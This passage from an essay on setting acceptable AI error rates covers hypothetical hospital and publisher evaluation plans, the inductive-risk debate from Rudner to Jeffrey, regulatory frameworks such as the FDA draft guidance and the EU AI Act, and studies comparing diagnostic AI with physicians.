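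2. **Define each failure and its limit.** *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends a separate "failure budget" for each use, even when both run on the same model. Each serious failure also needs its own limit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets separate limits for errors such as wrong amounts and wrong identifiers. The hospital limits dangerous answers, including missed emergencies, and correct diagnoses left off the list. The publisher limits copied passages and acceptable requests that the model refuses or ignores. It sets no limit on invented facts in stories.

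3. **Choose the pass rules.** The hospital requires every format to meet the limit on dangerous answers, because a patient whose doctor dictates notes gains nothing from the safety of typed ones. It weights omitted diagnoses by use. The publisher weights both of its failures by use, since it bears the cost whichever kind of request causes them.

4. **Collect realistic requests and split them.** One part is for checking the scorer and adjusting prompts. The other is for the final test, and nobody uses it before then.

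5. **Check the scorer.** The hospital's judge flags 190 of 200 answers that doctors consider dangerous, so it probably catches at least 91% of such answers. The hospital assumes 90% and has doctors check everything the judge flags. If doctors wrote some of the 200 specially for this check, those errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The publisher uses a program to find copied passages, and editors read the replies for refusals and ignored instructions.

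6. **Fix the sample sizes and run the test.** The numbers of failures allowed keep the chance of approving a model at the limit to about 5%.

| Failure | Limit | Answers tested | Failures allowed | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer | 0.5% in every format | 3,000 per format | 7 confirmed per format | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12 |
| Correct diagnosis left out | 10% | 1,000 | 83 | 70 |
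| Copied passage | 0.1% | 10,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Acceptable request refused or ignored | 5% | 1,000 | 38 | 34 |

7. **Decide.** The diagnostic assistant fails because one format, dictated notes, produced 12 dangerous answers. Its average across formats was only 0.15%, well below the limit. The hospital can leave out dictation, or fix the problem and test again on new cases. If it had only 500 dictated notes, even a perfect result would leave an upper bound of 0.6%, and the verdict for that format would be "insufficient evidence". The fiction assistant passes, although 10 of its 34 refused or ignored requests came from the 50 requests for ideas. A 20% failure rate there is annoying, but an author can ask again.

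8. **Test again after changes.** A new model, prompt template, search tool or group of users can change the failure rate and the accuracy of the scorer. If the hospital adds an instruction to reason step by step, it has to refit any confidence cutoff on answers produced with that instruction, and then repeat the final test on cases it hasn't used before.

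## Who decides how much error is acceptable

The hospital's test on 3,000 dictated notes could show that the diagnostic assistant gave 12 dangerous answers, but not that seven would have been acceptable, because someone has to judge how bad a dangerous answer is.

Suppose two doctors on the hospital's committee are judging a model that is right 99.5% of the time. One thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as 99 right ones do good, so her threshold is 99% and she approves the model. The other thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as 999 right ones do good, so his threshold is 99.9% and he rejects it. More testing wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on every number in the test.

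### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers call the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence "inductive risk". In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that it forces scientists to make ethical judgements:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore judged that the evidence is strong enough.
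4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is partly an ethical question.
5. So scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

Rudner pointed out that we want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

An evaluator who approves a model also accepts a hypothesis, such as "this model gives dangerous answers less than 0.5% of the time". The evaluator could mistakenly approve a dangerous model or reject a good one, and with a fixed number of test cases, reducing one risk increases the other. The hospital accepted a 5% chance of approving a note format whose failure rate was exactly at the limit. To lower that chance to 1%, it would have to allow at most five confirmed failures per format instead of seven. But a format with a true failure rate of 0.1% would then fail the test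 about 6% of the time, instead of less than 1%. The hospital can use statistics to calculate this trade-off, but it still has to decide which mistake is worse.

In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes overly strict regulation more likely, while leaving them out makes overly lenient regulation more likely. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* argues that scientific reasoning needs such values even in its internal stages. The two radiologists in SaFE-Scale, who disagreed widely over which answers were high-risk, faced a similar choice.

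Douglas distinguishes between using values to decide how much evidence to demand, which is legitimate, and treating values as evidence, which is not. A hospital can reasonably demand a longer test because missing an emergency is so harmful, but a developer can't conclude that its model is safe just because a delay would be expensive.

### Could evaluators leave the decision to others?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. This would keep scientific methods independent of ethical values and scientists' individual biases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes as a kind of objectivity.

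Jeffrey also argued that scientists couldn't choose one suitable level of evidence, because people use the same hypothesis for different decisions. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a mistake about its safety would be much worse if it went to children. His argument applies well to language models, since a hospital and a publisher may use the same one.

Suppose an evaluator finds 40 failures in 1,000 answers. Following Jeffrey, the evaluator would publish a failure rate of 4%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 5.4%. If the evaluator instead sets a limit of 5% and announces that the model passes, they can't use Jeffrey's reply as a defense, because a pass is a decision to accept the model. The evaluator chose the limit and also decided to ignore the margin of error, which extends above it. A hospital that needs a rate below 1% can't tell from a "pass" whether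 the model is good enough.

An evaluator who published only the 4% would avoid those decisions but would still have to judge what counts as a failure. If 30 of the 40 failures were answers that left out routine follow-up, an evaluator who didn't count such omissions would report 1%. Rudner anticipated the more general objection that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

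Even a score with no pass mark can affect people's lives. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict how children and their families would fare. The low scores suggest that such outcomes are hard to predict. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may miss a chance to target help better. The opposite mistake may lead them to waste money on algorithms that harm the people they should help. Researchers who interpret the scores therefore have to consider both mistakes, even though they are judging how predictable the outcomes are, not choosing a policy.

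Jeffrey's division of labour still works fairly well if evaluators report each kind of failure separately and give verdicts for several limits on the failure rate. A model with 40 failures in 1,000 answers passes at a limit of 10% and fails at 1%, but at 5% there is not enough evidence to decide. Each buyer can then choose the limit that suits its use. The evaluator still has to choose a confidence level, and using 95% by convention means adopting someone else's judgement.

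### What official and industry frameworks require

The US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a detailed procedure in its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The procedure applies when AI produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's "context of use", which covers the model's exact role and any other evidence that will help answer the question.

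The company then rates model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the results of a wrong decision would be. Together they determine the "model risk", and a higher risk calls for stricter acceptance criteria.

The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, a model checks whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A mistake could be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

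The second rating depends on what kind of error the manufacturer worries about. If a machine underfills one vial in five, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include an underfilled one. If it underfills one in a thousand, the sample has only a 5% chance of including an underfilled vial, so the extra check does little to reduce reliance on the model.

If a model isn't credible enough for its intended role, the company can change that role by adding other evidence. It can also test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or decide not to use the model for that purpose. Having a person check the output could become a loophole, because a reviewer who approves almost everything barely reduces the model's actual influence. The FDA partly addresses this by asking companies to evaluate the person and the AI together.

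Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life. Providers must state that accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test the systems against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance to suit the intended purpose. Neither article gives an error rate, so providers have to work out what is appropriate.

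These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for many systems, including those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. A diagnostic assistant that counts as a medical device would probably be in the second group, while a fiction-writing assistant would normally be in neither. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain technical standards, which may make "appropriate" more concrete.

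The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which covers AI in general, in 2023. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It doesn't prescribe a level of tolerance, because the right level depends on the use, the law and social norms. Instead, it gives organisations a process for identifying, measuring and managing risks, and advises them to stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable.

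Of the four frameworks, only MLCommons' AILuminate gives a fixed number, the 0.1% limit on violations for its top grade.

| Framework | Number or procedure | Who sets the limit | Uses covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Procedure | The company, in discussion with FDA | AI evidence for decisions about drugs | Draft, not binding |
| EU AI Act, accuracy duty | Neither; a general duty to be accurate and disclose the accuracy | The provider, with help from future standards | High-risk systems | Law, but the duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
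| NIST framework | Procedure | The organisation | Any AI system | Voluntary |
| AILuminate | Number for the top grade, comparison for the rest | MLCommons | Hazards in general chat | Voluntary |

IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026), which the company updated in October, still describes FDA's guidance as a draft.

A single error limit is easy to check, but it applies one judgement about harm to every use. A 0.1% limit might be too loose for a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers and needlessly strict for a tool that helps crime writers. A procedure for setting the limit can take the use into account, but it may leave the choice to the company that wants to sell the model.

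That company may also have an incentive to make its test results look good. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which covers risks from the most advanced models, warns that thresholds can encourage artificially low risk estimates. It also describes the lack of reliable estimates as the main limitation of such thresholds. The incentive is weaker for ordinary error rates that outsiders can remeasure. A hospital can weaken it further by setting the limit itself before the developer tests the model.

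### How much error people accept

People often accept fewer errors from AI than from other people. In February 2022, a radiology department in Denmark asked its staff what error rate they would accept from people and from AI models when reporting on knee osteoarthritis. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports that the average was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

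This was an informal poll of 44 people, including secretaries and administrative staff. One further person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI, was left out of the analysis. Including that answer raises the averages to 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, and shrinks the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3. The answers also varied widely. For AI, the standard deviation was 8.8 points, which is larger than the 6.8% average. If a hospital adopted that average as its limit, many of its own staff would reject it. The question also didn't distinguish between missing severe arthritis and slightly misjudging a mild case.

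Clinicians can also state a standard by comparison with specialists. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, ophthalmologists, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists considered two uses. About 64% wanted AI that screens for disease to be better than the average specialist, and 80% wanted this of AI that helps specialists make a diagnosis. Some went further and wanted it to beat the best specialist:

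| Specialty | Screening | Diagnostic support |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology and radiation oncology | 21.7% | 30.9% |
| Dermatology | 20.6% | 23.9% |
| Ophthalmology | 10.5% | 19.0% |

The FDA's approach would suggest a lower standard for diagnostic support, because a specialist's judgement reduces the model's influence. The clinicians may have been thinking about usefulness instead. A screening tool that is only as good as an average specialist can still save a lot of work, but a specialist gains little from a diagnostic tool that is worse than they are.

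In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they considered human error understandable. Most expected technology in healthcare not to make mistakes. This standard is hard to defend if it means keeping a radiologist who misses more cancers than the AI would.

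Two of the women made a stronger argument, that AI errors can be systematic. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers and their errors are independent. If both read every scan, together they will miss only 1%. Two copies of an AI model that also misses 10% may miss exactly the same cancers, in which case the second reading adds nothing. Real radiologists' errors aren't completely independent, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see, but the difference is still a good reason to consider how a hospital will combine its readers before setting an error limit for each one.

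All three studies are about tools for reading medical images, so their figures may not apply to language models. The figures also vary too much to provide a threshold. The studies are mainly useful for showing which errors people care about and why.

### "Better than a human" as a threshold

Evaluators can compare a model with people instead of directly choosing an acceptable number of errors, but they still have to choose which people to compare it with and which cases to give them. The reasoning behind the comparison is that if society already accepts a certain number of errors from doctors, it should accept a model that makes fewer.

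In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it uses a simulated panel of experts to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. The researchers compared it with physicians on 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on more typical emergency department cases. The accuracy figures come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*:

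| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Hard cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

MAI-DxO's result is impressive in all three comparisons, but its margin over physicians depended heavily on the cases. When physicians had textbooks and online references, the margin was 14 points smaller on the typical cases than on the hard ones, because physicians scored 11 points higher and MAI-DxO scored three points lower. Giving physicians those references also reduced the margin by 14 points.

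The physicians' scores would make poor acceptance thresholds. On the hard cases, a system that was right only 37% of the time would beat the physicians who had references, but few hospitals would let it diagnose patients on its own.

The study also compared the AI with individual generalists. A hospital would usually call in specialists for a baffling patient, but the study didn't include specialist teams, as EconoTimes points out. The AI should be compared with whatever care patients would receive without it, which ranges from a team of specialists to no doctor at all.

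Even doctors in the same specialty differ in accuracy. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, 26 radiologists took ten mock exams. Their marks averaged 85% and ranged from 75% to 92%, and the average radiologist passed only four of the ten exams. A model that scored 86% would be better than the average radiologist but worse than the best. If the hospital's own radiologists are among the best, replacing them with that model would increase errors.

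A model can also make fewer errors than a doctor but do more harm. Suppose that in 100 cases a doctor makes ten errors, one of them severe, while a model makes six, three of them severe. Comparing the model with humans is useful for deciding whether it would improve on current care, provided that the evaluator compares each kind of error separately.

### What simulated cases leave out

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulation worked in an earlier version of the Microsoft study. The system or physician began with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A language model with access to the full case file supplied the answers. When the file had no result for a test, the model invented one that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as potentially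 problematic, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

This is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what it needs to know. But the simulated patient answered in clinical language. Real patients may forget when their symptoms began, describe them vaguely or hide how much they drink. Invented test results that fit the case may also be tidier than real ones, since laboratories make mistakes and scans often reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests.

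The journal cases are also unusual. The journal's editors considered each diagnosis instructive enough to publish, whereas many people who see a doctor have something minor that gets better without treatment. A test that uses only published cases can't show how often a system would send such people for an unnecessary biopsy.

Scoring the diagnoses required a judgement about acceptable error. An LLM judge rated each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and Nori and colleagues counted 4 or 5 as correct because treatment would remain largely unchanged. Physicians independently checked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, usually because the judge was too strict. That supports the accuracy figures, but they count a score of 3 (partly correct) and a score of 1 (likely to lead to harmful care) as equally wrong, so they don't show how many of the wrong diagnoses were dangerous.

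Scores for final answers don't show how well a system reasons along the way. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study in which language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses. A doctor who uses a model early in a case needs that list, so a high score for the final answer may be a poor guide for that use.

Testing with real patients' records avoids some of these problems. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. The article still recommends using such models only to support doctors until researchers have tested them on new patients during their care.

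Microsoft plans a study of that kind with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This should show whether the system can handle real patients' answers, but researchers would also need to follow patients after treatment to find out whether it improves their health.
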